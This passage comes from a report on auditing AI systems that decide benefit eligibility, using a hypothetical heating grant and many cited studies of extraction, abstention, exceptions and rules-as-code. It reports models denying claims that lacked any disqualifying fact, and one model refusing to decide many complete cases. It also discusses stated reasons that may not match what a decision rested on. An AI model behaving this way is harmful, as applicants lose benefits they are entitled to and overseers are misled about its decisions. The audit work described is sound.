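| Weekly amount taken as monthly | "I spend $90 a week on prescriptions." | has a disability benefit, income $1,950 | "week" becomes "month" | eligible, then ineligible |
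| Take-home pay taken as gross pay | "I make $1,850 a month before tax and take home $1,700." | aged 60, no medical costs | $1,850 becomes $1,790 | ineligible, then eligible |
| Another person's fact | "I'm 58 and live with my sister, who is 63." | no disability benefit, income $1,700 | 63 becomes 57 | ineligible both times |
| Missed negation | "I no longer get a disability benefit." | aged 58, income $1,700 | "no longer" becomes "still" | ineligible, then eligible |
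| Outdated fact | "I made $1,700 a month until March and $1,950 since." | aged 60, no medical costs, applies in June | the two amounts change places | ineligible, then eligible |
| Conflicting documents | "My income is $1,750 a month." | aged 60, no medical costs, pay stub for that month shows $1,950 | the pay stub shows $1,750 | abstain, then eligible |
| Invented value | "I take several prescriptions." | aged 60, income $1,950 | adds "They cost me $90 a week." | abstain, then eligible |

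Each test should isolate one misreading. The applicant in the third row has no disability benefit because one would mask the error.

A system can identify the pay period correctly and still miscalculate monthly income. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* reproduces a 2020 CalFresh hearing decision in which San Diego County multiplied a Target worker's fortnightly pay of $336 by 2.167 to get $728.11 a month. The factor is 2.167 rather than 2 because a year has 26 fortnights but only 12 months. If the heating-grant applicant received $900 every two weeks, she would have $1,950 a month. A system that doubled the payment would get $1,800, exactly the ordinary limit, and would approve her without considering her medical costs.

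A model may also confuse the two amounts that a pay stub usually lists, one for the current pay period and one for the year so far. The checks in *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, cover the two separately. An auditor can likewise ask the model for each amount separately, using a stub from January, when the two may be equal, and one from November, when they are far apart.

Negation is harder to read correctly when it covers a list or occurs next to a fact about someone else. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* reports that, in Japanese primary-care notes, many errors came from phrases such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative". The researchers thought even experts would struggle to agree on how to read some of these. An applicant who writes "disability benefit, pension: none" creates a similar problem, and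 asking her what she meant may be the only safe response.

*Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* gives the example of a patient who denies a family history of heart disease but then mentions a grandfather's heart attack. It also reports that models mistook conditions a doctor was only considering for ones the patient had. For the heating grant, a model could make a similar mistake by treating an applicant who has applied for a disability benefit and expects to get it as someone who already receives it.

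Contradictions are easy to overlook because each document makes sense by itself. In one test from *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o missed 22% of the documents that contained a contradictory sentence and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. Current models are probably much better at this, but an agency should test them on its own files.

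Invented values were less common in two medical studies. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a field without support from the text in 21 of 864 cases. The tool in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* invented a drug dose in six of 300 cases and had other extraction failures in 22. It made fewer logical errors than extraction errors, though it used fixed rules for the logic.

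These seven misreadings are a starting list. *MedError* sorts 1,187 extraction errors from real medical records into 25 classes. An auditor should add a test whenever a new kind of misreading appears in a real file.

Some mistakes happen before the language model receives any text. If scanning software turns $1,950 into $1,550, a stronger model won't recover the lost digit. The auditor can give the system the same letter twice, once as a photo and once as typed text. If the system misreads only the photo, the agency needs better scanning.

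### Securities at the German central bank

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lends to banks against collateral and accepts a bond only if it meets legal and financial criteria. The evidence is in the bonds' prospectuses, which can run to hundreds of pages, often with German and English side by side. Hamotskyi and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Command-R, on a simplified version of six criteria. The test set had 145 prospectuses, most of them annotated by two people, which gave 285 annotated documents.

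The models extracted the relevant facts and put them in a standard form. For the four simpler criteria, a separate step then judged the extracted values without access to the prospectus. This makes it harder for a model to rely on information from its training about the company that issued the bond.

| Criterion | Requirement | Llama | Command-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal amount | fixed and unconditional | 100% | 97% |
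| Type of instrument | an accepted type | 99% | 98% |
| Coupon | an accepted interest structure | 99% | 97% |
| Currency | euro, dollar, pound or yen | 94% | 93% |
| Redemption at maturity | issuer repays the principal in full | 90% | 96% |
| Status | not subordinated to other debt | 87% | 89% |

These accuracy figures are for the eligible securities. Status was the hardest criterion for both models. Redemption at maturity was also difficult, and was the only criterion on which either model scored below 98% for ineligible securities. Both criteria depend on legal wording that varies between prospectuses, whereas a currency is easy to recognise.

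A security had to pass all six criteria, so one mistake was enough to reject it. Accuracy on the whole decision was therefore lower, at 82% for Llama and 84% for Command-R, compared with 60% for an earlier system without a large language model. Of the securities Command-R accepted, 91% were eligible, but it accepted only 82% of all eligible securities. The researchers consider this caution suitable for a bank that wants to avoid bad collateral. A benefits agency with the same results would wrongly refuse 18% of eligible applicants.

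The study also suggests that correct judgments can hide extraction errors. Both models judged the type of instrument correctly at least 98% of the time, yet it was one of the two hardest values to extract. Hamotskyi and colleagues give the principal amount as an example. If the model extracts the wrong sum from the prospectus, it will still mark the criterion as met as long as that sum is fixed.

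Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weaker evidence about current models. The scores may also overstate how well the models read, because the system had human annotations of the issuers' standard terms and usually gave those annotations priority over what the model had extracted.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

Clinical trials provide some of the best evidence on how well models read facts from long, untidy records. In a study described in Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* (2026), a system from the company Dyania Health screened patients for a trial of a rare heart disease. Doctors checked its answers to 77 questions for each of 100 randomly chosen patients. The system got 7,409 of the 7,700 answers right (96.2%), but it got all 77 right for only 12 patients.

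The doctors also checked 200 randomly chosen rejections and agreed with 198. The system rejected more than 1,400 patients, so at that 1% error rate it may have wrongly rejected about 14. The Wilson interval for the error rate is 0.3–3.6%, which corresponds to between about four and 50 patients. By comparison, the system found 30 patients whom the trial could recruit immediately. Routine screening in the previous 90 days had missed 29 of those 30, so the system was still very useful.

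RECTIFIER, a system that screened patients for a heart failure trial, has been compared with trained staff. The review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that RECTIFIER's accuracy on 13 criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, while the staff's ranged from 91.7% to 100%. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that TrialGPT, the best-known earlier system, judged 87.3% of criteria correctly. These figures don't show which system is more accurate, because the two were tested on different patients and criteria.

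Patient-level results can rest on very few people. UT Health San Antonio adapted TrialGPT to its own records and tested it on 149 cases. *Translating evidence into practice* reports that the system found 81.8% of eligible patients, while manual screening found 36.4%. These percentages are consistent with only 11 eligible patients, of whom the system found nine and staff found four. The 95% confidence interval for the system's rate would then be 52–95%.

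*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version, TrialGPT 2.0, in real clinics. For about 91% of 288 past cases, its top ten suggestions included at least one trial that a clinician recommended. In a six-month test on 27 new cases, it contributed 69% of the trials the doctors finally chose. These results are strong evidence that the system helps doctors find trials, but they don't measure how accurately it reads each fact. Errors also matter less here than in benefits decisions, because a doctor can ignore nine poor suggestions but a benefits applicant gets only one decision.

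In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, models disagreed with human reviewers more often when the criterion was longer. An auditor should therefore include plenty of test cases for the longest provisions.

### When facts are missing or conflict

Like the answer key, the system needs to allow "cannot tell" as a result for each criterion, alongside "met" and "not met". Without that option, it has to treat missing information as a yes or a no, which is how Tennessee's system came to overlook people whose records lacked an indicator.

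The system should handle conflicting facts the same way. Suppose the heating-grant applicant gives her income as $1,950 but her pay stub shows $2,100. If the agency has a rule about which source to trust, the system should follow it. Otherwise it can try both values. Both are below her $2,200 limit, so she qualifies either way and the agency doesn't need to ask her about the difference. If the stub showed $2,250, the two values would lead to different decisions, and the system should ask her which is correct.

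When the system can abstain, there are more ways for it to be wrong:

| Correct result | System approves | System denies | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | correct | wrongful denial | needless request |
| Ineligible | wrongful approval | correct | needless request |
| Cannot tell | premature approval | premature denial | correct |

The auditor should report each of these separately, because a single accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 56% of the test cases lack a necessary fact, a system can score 56% by abstaining every time.

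Needless requests delay payments, and some people don't reply or, like DiJuana Davis in Tennessee, don't receive the letter. But a wrongful denial is usually worse, so an agency has to decide how many needless requests it would accept to prevent one.

In a hypothetical comparison, system A makes 20 wrongful denials and 30 needless requests for every 1,000 complete applications, while system B makes five wrongful denials and 150 needless requests. B therefore prevents 15 wrongful denials but adds 120 needless requests, or eight for each denial prevented. An agency should choose B if it considers a wrongful denial more than eight times as bad as a needless request, and A if it considers it less than eight times as bad. The agency should set its own ratio before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick one to favour a particular product.

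An alternative is to set a maximum error rate for the values that the system accepts without review, and then measure how many it can accept within that limit. The limit should apply to each attribute separately, because an average error rate of 1% across the five heating-grant attributes could mean that the system misreads 5% of medical costs and makes no errors on the other four attributes.

### Stanford's test with Colorado's labour department

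*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on abstention in benefits decisions. The Stanford researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the internal guide it uses to train unemployment adjudicators. The researchers wrote 250 questions, most of them about whether a worker who quit or lost a job could get benefits. They left one to four critical facts out of 56% of the questions, so the correct answer to those was "inconclusive".

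Four AI products received the relevant law and guidance with each question. They answered 84 to 90% of the complete questions correctly, but on average recognised only 15% of the inconclusive ones. Their overall scores ranged from 42 to 54%, all lower than a system that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, even though none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with one missing fact were especially difficult, presumably because they looked complete. Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 7% of these as inconclusive. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the cases with four missing facts.

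The prompt probably explains part of this. It asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the models could decline to decide. When the researchers added detailed instructions, including one to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, the results changed considerably:

| System | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
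| Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3, basic prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, basic prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% | 80% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |

GPT-5.2 became good at noticing missing facts but also refused to decide many complete cases. SPEC, the researchers' own method, largely avoids this trade-off by dividing the work between three agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions:

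1. One agent turns the law and guidance into a checklist of requirements, without looking for the answer.
2. Another compares each requirement with the facts. It quotes the passage that satisfies the requirement or marks the requirement as unaddressed, and judges whether the gap could affect the outcome.
3. A supervising agent reviews both results and can overrule them. SPEC decides the case only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs.

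The separate supervisor seems to matter most. Merging it with the second agent lowered accuracy on inconclusive cases from 89% to 70%. SPEC ran on Sonnet 4.5, which recognised only 44% of the inconclusive cases with detailed instructions alone, so the improvement came from the method rather than a stronger model.

Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice, because an earlier study found that human adjudicators looked for more facts in 87% of claims. SPEC's advantage over the basic prompts is likely to be larger. But its lead over GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions would shrink from nine percentage points to about two if 87% of cases were inconclusive and each system's accuracy on each type of case stayed the same.

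The test is also simpler than real adjudication. The researchers made cases inconclusive by removing facts from complete ones, while real claimants give vague answers and employers dispute them. An agency considering a method like SPEC should test it on real files with such disputes. It should also repeat the comparison with current models, which may need less help to identify missing facts.

### Asking the applicant

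A system that detects a missing fact still has to ask a useful question and interpret the reply correctly. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* with BeNYfits, a benchmark based on plain-language rules for 82 benefits and services in New York City. The system starts with the rules but no facts about the household. It questions an applicant simulated by another language model until it is ready to decide which programmes the household qualifies for.

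GPT-4o with written reasoning reached an F1 of 0.36, about the same as random guessing, after an average of 15.8 questions. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result with ordinary prompting, an F1 of 0.42 after an average of 23.7 questions.

The researchers' own method, ProADA, reached 0.56 with 16.5 questions. It has a model write each programme's rules as Python code and then runs the code without any facts. Whenever the code needs a missing fact, the model asks the applicant, stores the answer and runs the code again. For the heating grant, the first question might be about residence, and the conversation would end if the answer is no.

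Even ProADA got only 63% of decisions right on a set of households chosen to test as many parts of the rules as possible, and it found only 39% of the cases where someone was eligible. One of the researchers took the system's place for 39 decisions from that set and got 90% right. On a more typical set of households, ProADA's accuracy was 87%, but refusing everyone would have scored about 85%. All of these models are now old, so the kinds of mistakes they made are more useful to an auditor than their scores.

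With ordinary prompting, the models often stopped before they had the necessary facts, or asked only about the applicant when another member of the household might qualify. They sometimes repeated a question in slightly different words. ProADA and the ordinarily prompted models both mixed up household members, though ProADA did better when the applicant gave people's names. ProADA also could not continue if the applicant answered "I don't know".

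An auditor can test for these failures by preparing several replies to the same question. For example, the heating-grant applicant might write only that she "spends $90 on prescriptions", and the system might ask how often. If the reply is "every week", the system should record $390 a month and decide the case again. If the reply is "it depends on the month" or "I don't know", the system should ask for receipts or refer her to a caseworker.

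## Testing whether the model combines the criteria correctly

A wrong decision doesn't reveal whether the system misread the letter or misapplied the rule, so the auditor runs the same test cases in three ways:

1. The system receives the letter and the rules and decides the case as it normally would.
2. The model receives the rules and the verified facts in place of the letter, so a wrong decision means that it applied the rules incorrectly.
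3. The model extracts the facts from the letter, and the answer key computes the decision from them. If the key is right, a wrong decision means that the model misread the letter.

Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 cases:

| Run | Wrong decisions | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, model decides | 60 | reading and applying the rules |
| Verified facts, model decides | 18 | applying the rules |
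| Extracted facts, answer key decides | 47 | reading |

Misreading the text is a larger problem for this system than misapplying the rules. The system now makes 60 errors. It would make 18 if it read perfectly, and 47 if perfect code applied the rules instead of the model. An agency that can make only one repair should improve the reading.

### Why the two kinds of error do not add up

The runs with verified facts and with the answer key produce 65 errors between them, but the whole system makes only 60. The totals can differ because a misreading and a misapplied rule sometimes affect the same applicant. Suppose the model treats the heating grant's "60 or over OR receives a disability benefit" as if it required both, and also misreads the letters of three residents:

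| Applicant | Misreading | Correct result | Extracted facts, answer key | Verified facts, model | Letter, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58, disability benefit, $90 a week on prescriptions, income $1,950 | takes $90 as a monthly sum | eligible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 58, no disability benefit, sister aged 63, income $1,700 | takes 63 as the applicant's age | ineligible | wrong | right | right |
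| 60, disability benefit, income $1,700 | misses the disability benefit | eligible | right | right | wrong |

The woman with the $90 prescriptions counts as an error in both separate runs but as only one error for the whole system. The mistakes cancel for the applicant with no disability benefit, because the model gets her age wrong but then refuses her anyway by requiring a disability benefit as well. Neither mistake alone harms the 60-year-old, but together they cause a wrongful denial.

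In one possible breakdown of the 1,000 cases, four fail in both separate runs, so the 65 errors come from 61 cases. When the model does everything itself, the mistakes cancel in three of those 61, leaving 58 failures. Two other cases fail only when the mistakes combine, bringing the total to 60.

Auditors should therefore compare the runs case by case instead of subtracting totals. In this breakdown, moving the rules into code would correct 16 of the model's wrong decisions but introduce three new ones, in cases where a mistake in reading the text and a mistake in combining the criteria used to cancel out. Staff who saw those three might blame the new code, although the model misread the text.

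Some differences between runs will be random, so the auditor should repeat each run and look for the cases whose results change consistently.

The run with verified facts may also overstate how well the model applies the rules, because a short list of values is easier to work with than a long letter. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on US bankruptcy law, which lets people protect some of their property from creditors up to dollar limits. Irrelevant facts and opinions did little harm to the strongest models on the simpler tasks, but they lowered the scores of all the reasoning models on the hardest task, which was to work out the best way to protect everything a person owned. An auditor can check for this effect by giving the model the verified facts and the letter together. If the model makes more errors than with the facts alone, the letter is interfering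 with how it applies the rules.

### Errors in the facts and the scoring

OpenExempt can also supply the correct answers to earlier steps of a problem, to separate mistakes in the current step from mistakes carried over. This usually raised scores. But four of the six reasoning models did worse with these answers when Servantez and colleagues asked for the total value of unprotected property. The researchers suspect that training accustomed these models to working through a problem from the beginning.

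Inconsistencies in the OpenExempt benchmark may be a simpler explanation for part of the decline. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests of rule-following and found that some of OpenExempt's supplied amounts conflicted with its final answers. In one case, the supplied step protected only $4,450 of an $8,200 car, while the final answer protected all of it. In one part of the benchmark, 33 of 100 records had such conflicts.

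Xiao and Cai then turned 69 records into a simpler task and gave them to three small current models, with the original amounts, with corrected amounts and with none:

| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

The faulty amounts probably caused most of Haiku's errors. They may not explain the earlier decline, because Xiao and Cai used different models and changed the task. But an auditor who gives a model wrong "verified" facts won't be measuring whether it combines the criteria correctly. It is also safer to supply only attribute values, such as medical costs of $390 a month, and not calculated results, such as an income limit of $2,200. If the auditor gets the limit wrong, the test measures whether the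 model accepts the mistake.

The auditor should also check the scoring software. Xiao and Cai examined a tax test from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, whose scorer deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every whole-number answer when the correct amount was zero. When the researchers fixed both faults and rescored the same responses, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. If a model does surprisingly badly with verified facts, the auditor should read some of its wrong answers before drawing any conclusion.

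### How OR and AND hide errors

A mistake about one criterion changes the decision only if the other criteria don't already determine it. With two criteria, a mistake about one doesn't change the decision if they are joined by OR and the applicant meets the other, or if they are joined by AND and the applicant fails the other.

The heating grant shows how much this matters. If the model gets one of the yes-or-no questions wrong, the applicant's other attributes can combine in 24 ways, counting income as three bands:

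| Question the model gets wrong | Combinations in which the decision changes |
|---|---|
| Is the applicant a resident? | 9 of 24 |
| Is the applicant 60 or over? | 3 of 24 |
| Does the applicant receive a disability benefit? | 3 of 24 |
| Do medical costs exceed $300? | 3 of 24 |

Every applicant must be a resident, so a mistake about residence changes the decision for anyone who meets the remaining conditions. A mistake about age changes the decision only for residents who have a low enough income and no disability benefit. If all combinations of the criteria were equally common, a model that misjudged age in 8% of cases would get only 1% of decisions wrong as a result, so an audit of final decisions would miss seven-eighths of the age mistakes.

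When criteria are joined by AND, a mistake about one of them changes the decision only for people who meet the others. If an applicant lives outside the area, for example, no mistake about age, income or prescriptions can change the refusal. Almost any model will therefore look competent on a test set full of clearly ineligible people.

To find the hidden errors, the auditor should ask the model to mark each criterion as "met", "not met" or "cannot tell", and compare its marks with the answer key. If the model had the right facts but marked a criterion wrongly, it misapplied that criterion, for example by treating costs of exactly $300 as more than $300. If every mark is right but the decision is wrong, the model combined the results incorrectly. These marks, like a list of extracted facts, may not be what the model based its decision on.

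Code can also contain masked errors. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes reference programs for thousands of legal and policy questions. In one tax case, Alice should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. Xiao and Cai found that the program counted her father twice and left Alice out. The total was still $4,000, so the answer passed. The same code would give a taxpayer without dependants no exemption.

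### Nested exceptions

An exception can have exceptions of its own. Suppose a new version of the heating grant ignored medical costs that an insurer repays, unless the repayment takes more than six months. For a 60-year-old resident with an income of $1,950, the correct results would be:

| Monthly medical costs | Insurer repays them | Repayment takes over six months | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
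| $90 | no | does not apply | ineligible |
| $390 | no | does not apply | eligible |
| $390 | yes | no | ineligible |
| $390 | yes | yes | eligible |

The result reverses with each added exception, so a model that overlooks the last one gets the wrong answer. An auditor should include a case for each level of exception, because a model that succeeds at one level may fail at the next.

Simpson and colleagues built a test around such rules. Of its 225 cases, 56 concern the Life in the UK requirement for British citizenship, 43 concern the English-language requirement for citizenship, 68 use an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 use an invented construction insurance policy. Like an auditor's run with verified facts, the test involves no letters.

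The spacecraft law normally requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission:

```
flight_ready = (hours >= 500 AND licence)
            OR (age >= 60 AND NOT orbital)
            OR hours >= 1000
```

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. All seven errors were wrongful denials. In one of them, it refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three attempts, although the 1,000 hours were enough. A majority vote over several answers would not have helped, as the 70 failed repeat trials on these cases showed. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right but made two mistakes on the insurance policy. The two citizenship requirements have simpler rules, and every frontier model tested on them had a perfect score.

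Simpson and colleagues describe two failure patterns. In *exemption anchoring*, an applicant fails the main route and the model gives too little weight to an exemption that would be sufficient on its own. In *exception chain collapse*, the model mistakes which exception overrides which. These names describe the models' answers, and the study did not establish what causes either pattern. The result of 61 out of 68 is not a typical accuracy rate, because the researchers added 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed.

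### The corrective prompt

Simpson and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Opus 4.6's wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but its wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. It wrongly approved people with 499 flight hours, people with expired medical certificates, and people over 60 who wanted to fly orbital missions.

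This was only one prompt, and a better one might have worked. The researchers planned to test three others but had not done so by July 2026. The result is still a good reason to rerun the full set of cases after any prompt change. An agency that retested only the seven failures would have found three of them corrected and might have released a much worse system.

### Changes under the same model name

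Most of the failures disappeared within weeks. In April 2026, under the same model name and with the same prompt, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. GPT-5.4 got all 58 insurance cases right, along with 16 new ones. Neither company had announced a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the spacecraft cases fell from 62 to 60, though a change that small could be due to chance.

Chance is unlikely to explain the Opus 4.6 result, because the model had failed the same seven cases so consistently. A fault in the test software is harder to rule out. An earlier version of the study gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 of 11 on one set of insurance cases because the software had cut off some responses and marked them wrong. The corrected score was 7 of 11. The researchers also withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4's reasoning settings after they could not reproduce it. An agency should keep the full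 responses from every test so it can later tell a change in the model from a fault in the scoring.

Because the original cases were becoming too easy, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right on its low reasoning setting and 19 on its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. The three set-ups that made mistakes all wrongly approved the same claim. The project in that claim was large enough for an exception that widens cover, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. The first author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the expected answers for the insurance cases, and no insurance professional checked them.

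### Aethis's own engine and LegalBench

Aethis, the researchers' company, is piloting its rules engine with UK immigration solicitors. The engine's score of 225 out of 225 was guaranteed, because the researchers defined a correct answer as whatever the written-out rules produce, and the engine runs those same rules. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the engine would handle real applicants.

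LegalBench provides a fairer test because other people wrote its questions. The engine needed help from a language model here, since the cases were in ordinary text. Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, and the engine decided from them. Across nine tasks, the results were:

| System | Correct answers out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 extracts, engine decides | 900 (94.8%) |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
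| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4's low score comes mostly from the format of the prompt. LegalBench's standard prompts include several worked examples. With these prompts, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 304 of 308 questions about one type of contract clause. When the researchers removed the examples, its accuracy on half of those questions rose from 54% to 93%. The engine got 97% of them right.

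The engine's lead over the two Claude models is real but small, and it depends on the task. Simpson and colleagues chose three of the nine tasks because their rules had several parts, and had seen those test cases while tuning the system. On one of these tasks, the engine got all 27 cases right and Sonnet 4.6 on its own got 16. On the other six tasks, which they picked at random, the engine's lead over either Claude model was small enough to be due to chance.

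The gain also depended on the model that extracted the facts. In a task on hearsay evidence, adding the engine raised accuracy from 77% to 90% with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 83% to 86% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7, the stronger model, made fewer composition errors for the engine to prevent.

### Results on newer models

Newer models handle exceptions much better. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a stated definition of "not" in chains of abstract rules. The definition matters when rules form a loop, as when a household gets grant A unless it gets grant B, and grant B unless it gets grant A. Under one definition, the household qualifies for A if it gets A in any consistent outcome. Under another, it qualifies only if it gets A in every consistent outcome. A third definition leaves the question undecided.

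Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt specified which reading of the rules to use. When it did not, both models used the same default reading, which may not be the one a particular law requires. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Reordering the rules changed their answers on more than half of the problems. An agency that wants to run a small model on its own computers should therefore shuffle the rules as part of the audit.

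Long calculations are still difficult for small models. On 300 tax problems, Xiao and Cai found that GPT-6 Luna got 87% right, Haiku 5.5 got 75% and Gemma 4 got 73%. These scores reflect the researchers' corrections to 27 reference answers that had ignored an instruction to enter zero in place of a negative number. A current model will probably make few mistakes with a rule as short as the heating grant's, but a programme with dozens of linked amounts needs its own test.

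The tools a model is given can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search a statute and run code instead of reading the whole text in one prompt. On hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, but the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, fell from 34% to 11%. They counted any attempt over ten minutes as wrong, which may explain part of the fall. An auditor should test the exact set-up the agency will use, because results for the same model with different tools may not carry over.

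### Whether code should apply the rules

Repeatability is a more lasting advantage of code than accuracy, which is no longer the main reason to use code, at least for short rules and strong models. Two applicants with the same recorded facts get the same result until someone changes the code. Code can also record each step, such as `high_costs: 390 > 300, true`, so the applicant can see which fact to dispute.

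Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested language models on four sets of rules, both alone and with a solver that applies the rules to facts the model extracts. On airline baggage fees, the open model GPT-OSS 120B got 38% right alone and 100% with the solver. Rewording the questions lowered its accuracy to 27% alone and 98% with the solver. Since the solver always gives the same result for the same facts, the two-point drop came from extraction. The comparison probably overstates the solver's benefit, because the models were fairly weak and their answers without the solver were very short.

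The tax results show the main risk of using code, which is that flaws in the code can limit every model that relies on it. All four models scored exactly 31% with the solver, which was better than they did alone. Since their reading ability differed, the identical scores suggest that the code was limiting them. Nair and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the rules as code and acknowledge that some of the code had gaps. Better checking can help a great deal. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that turns tax forms into code and checks every cell against tax returns that people had prepared. It got all 51 test returns right, while the best language model alone got 66% right. Benefit programmes seldom have such a set of worked examples, so an agency may have to create them.

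Code must also return a single answer where the policy may allow several. For 94 of the 300 baggage questions, the solver found two or three permissible fees because the policy did not specify which bag travels free. Nair and colleagues set the solver to choose the lowest. An agency should record a choice like this with the experts' other interpretations.

Code helps little when a rule's terms need judgment. On workplace conduct rules, the models scored between 95% and 96% alone and between 93% and 97% with the solver. Code would have the same problem with a rule about people who are "medically frail". The log might contain `medically_frail: false`, which looks like a fact but is a model's judgment. An auditor should test that field as a separate decision.

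Finally, code cannot correct a misreading of the text. In the example of 1,000 cases, 47 errors remain even with perfect code. The results on LegalBench were similar. Of the engine's 49 errors, 46 came from the six randomly chosen tasks, which mostly involved classifying a single passage, so the code could do little to help.

For most benefits, an agency should put thresholds, dates and exceptions into code and use the model to find the facts. Even if a current model applies the rules just as accurately, code is easier to inspect, and an update to the model cannot change it. The argument is weaker for programmes that depend mostly on judgment, because the code would mostly pass on the model's output.

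An agency could also run both the model and the code, and send cases where their answers differ to a caseworker. In the breakdown above, they would give different answers on 19 of the 1,000 cases. If the caseworker got all 19 right, the errors would fall from 47 with code alone to 44. The improvement is small because both methods usually make the same mistake when they rely on the same misreading.

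### What to audit under each design

Some systems have a model write new code for each case, which loses much of the repeatability because two similar applicants may get different programs. DeonticBench tested this approach with models that are now old, and many of their programs ran normally but gave the wrong answer. Among the hard cases that three OpenAI models failed every time, more than 90% of the errors in housing law came from applying the wrong rule. The most common cause was wrong facts in tax calculations and faulty arithmetic in baggage fees. An auditor can sort errors into the same categories under any design.

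| Design | What the auditor still has to test |
|---|---|
| One model reads and decides | Reading, each criterion and the final combination; consistency over repeated runs; everything again after a change to the model or prompt |
| Model extracts facts, code decides | Reading and unit conversions; each line of code against the law; how the code treats unknown values; relevant facts that have no field; any field that contains a judgment |
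| Model drafts the code, people check it, code decides | Provisions missing from the draft; choices between possible meanings; the source of the facts in each case; the code again when the law changes |
| Model writes new code for each case | Reading, choice of rule and arithmetic in a sample of programs; whether applicants with the same facts get the same result |

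## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the decision

A model can mark every criterion correctly and reach the right decision, yet have based that decision on something else. An auditor therefore has to check whether the file supports the stated reason, whether that reason would justify the decision under the rules, and whether the decision depended on it.

Suppose the heating-grant system refuses a 58-year-old resident who receives a disability benefit, spends $390 a month on prescriptions and has an income of $2,300. The refusal is correct, because even the higher income limit is only $2,200. The system might explain it in several ways:

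| Stated reason | True of the file | Would justify the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Her income is above $2,200 | yes | yes |
| She is under 60 | yes | no, because she gets a disability benefit |
| She is under 60 and gets no disability benefit | no | yes, if it were true |

An auditor can fill in this table from the file and the rules, but can't tell from them what the decision depended on. The model might refuse everyone who mentions living with a relative, then pick a reason that fits. Its explanation about this applicant's income would be true and legally sound, but it would also wrongly refuse an eligible applicant who lives with her sister.

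An appeal can usually proceed without anyone knowing what the decision depended on. The federal rule in eCFR's *Content of notice* requires a Medicaid notice to clearly state the specific reasons for the action and cite the regulations or the change in law behind it. The applicant can then dispute the facts or the rule. Some appeals lead to a de novo hearing, which eCFR defines as one that "starts over from the beginning". The California Department of Social Services' *SHD Paraphrased Regulations* (2016) says the decision after such a hearing must give its reasons and identify the supporting evidence and regulations. A hearing officer can meet these requirements without knowing how the model reached its answer, although a hidden reason would matter in court if it were unlawful, such as the applicant's race.

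An auditor has to predict how the system will treat future applicants, so it matters what the model responds to.

### Changing a fact the model cites

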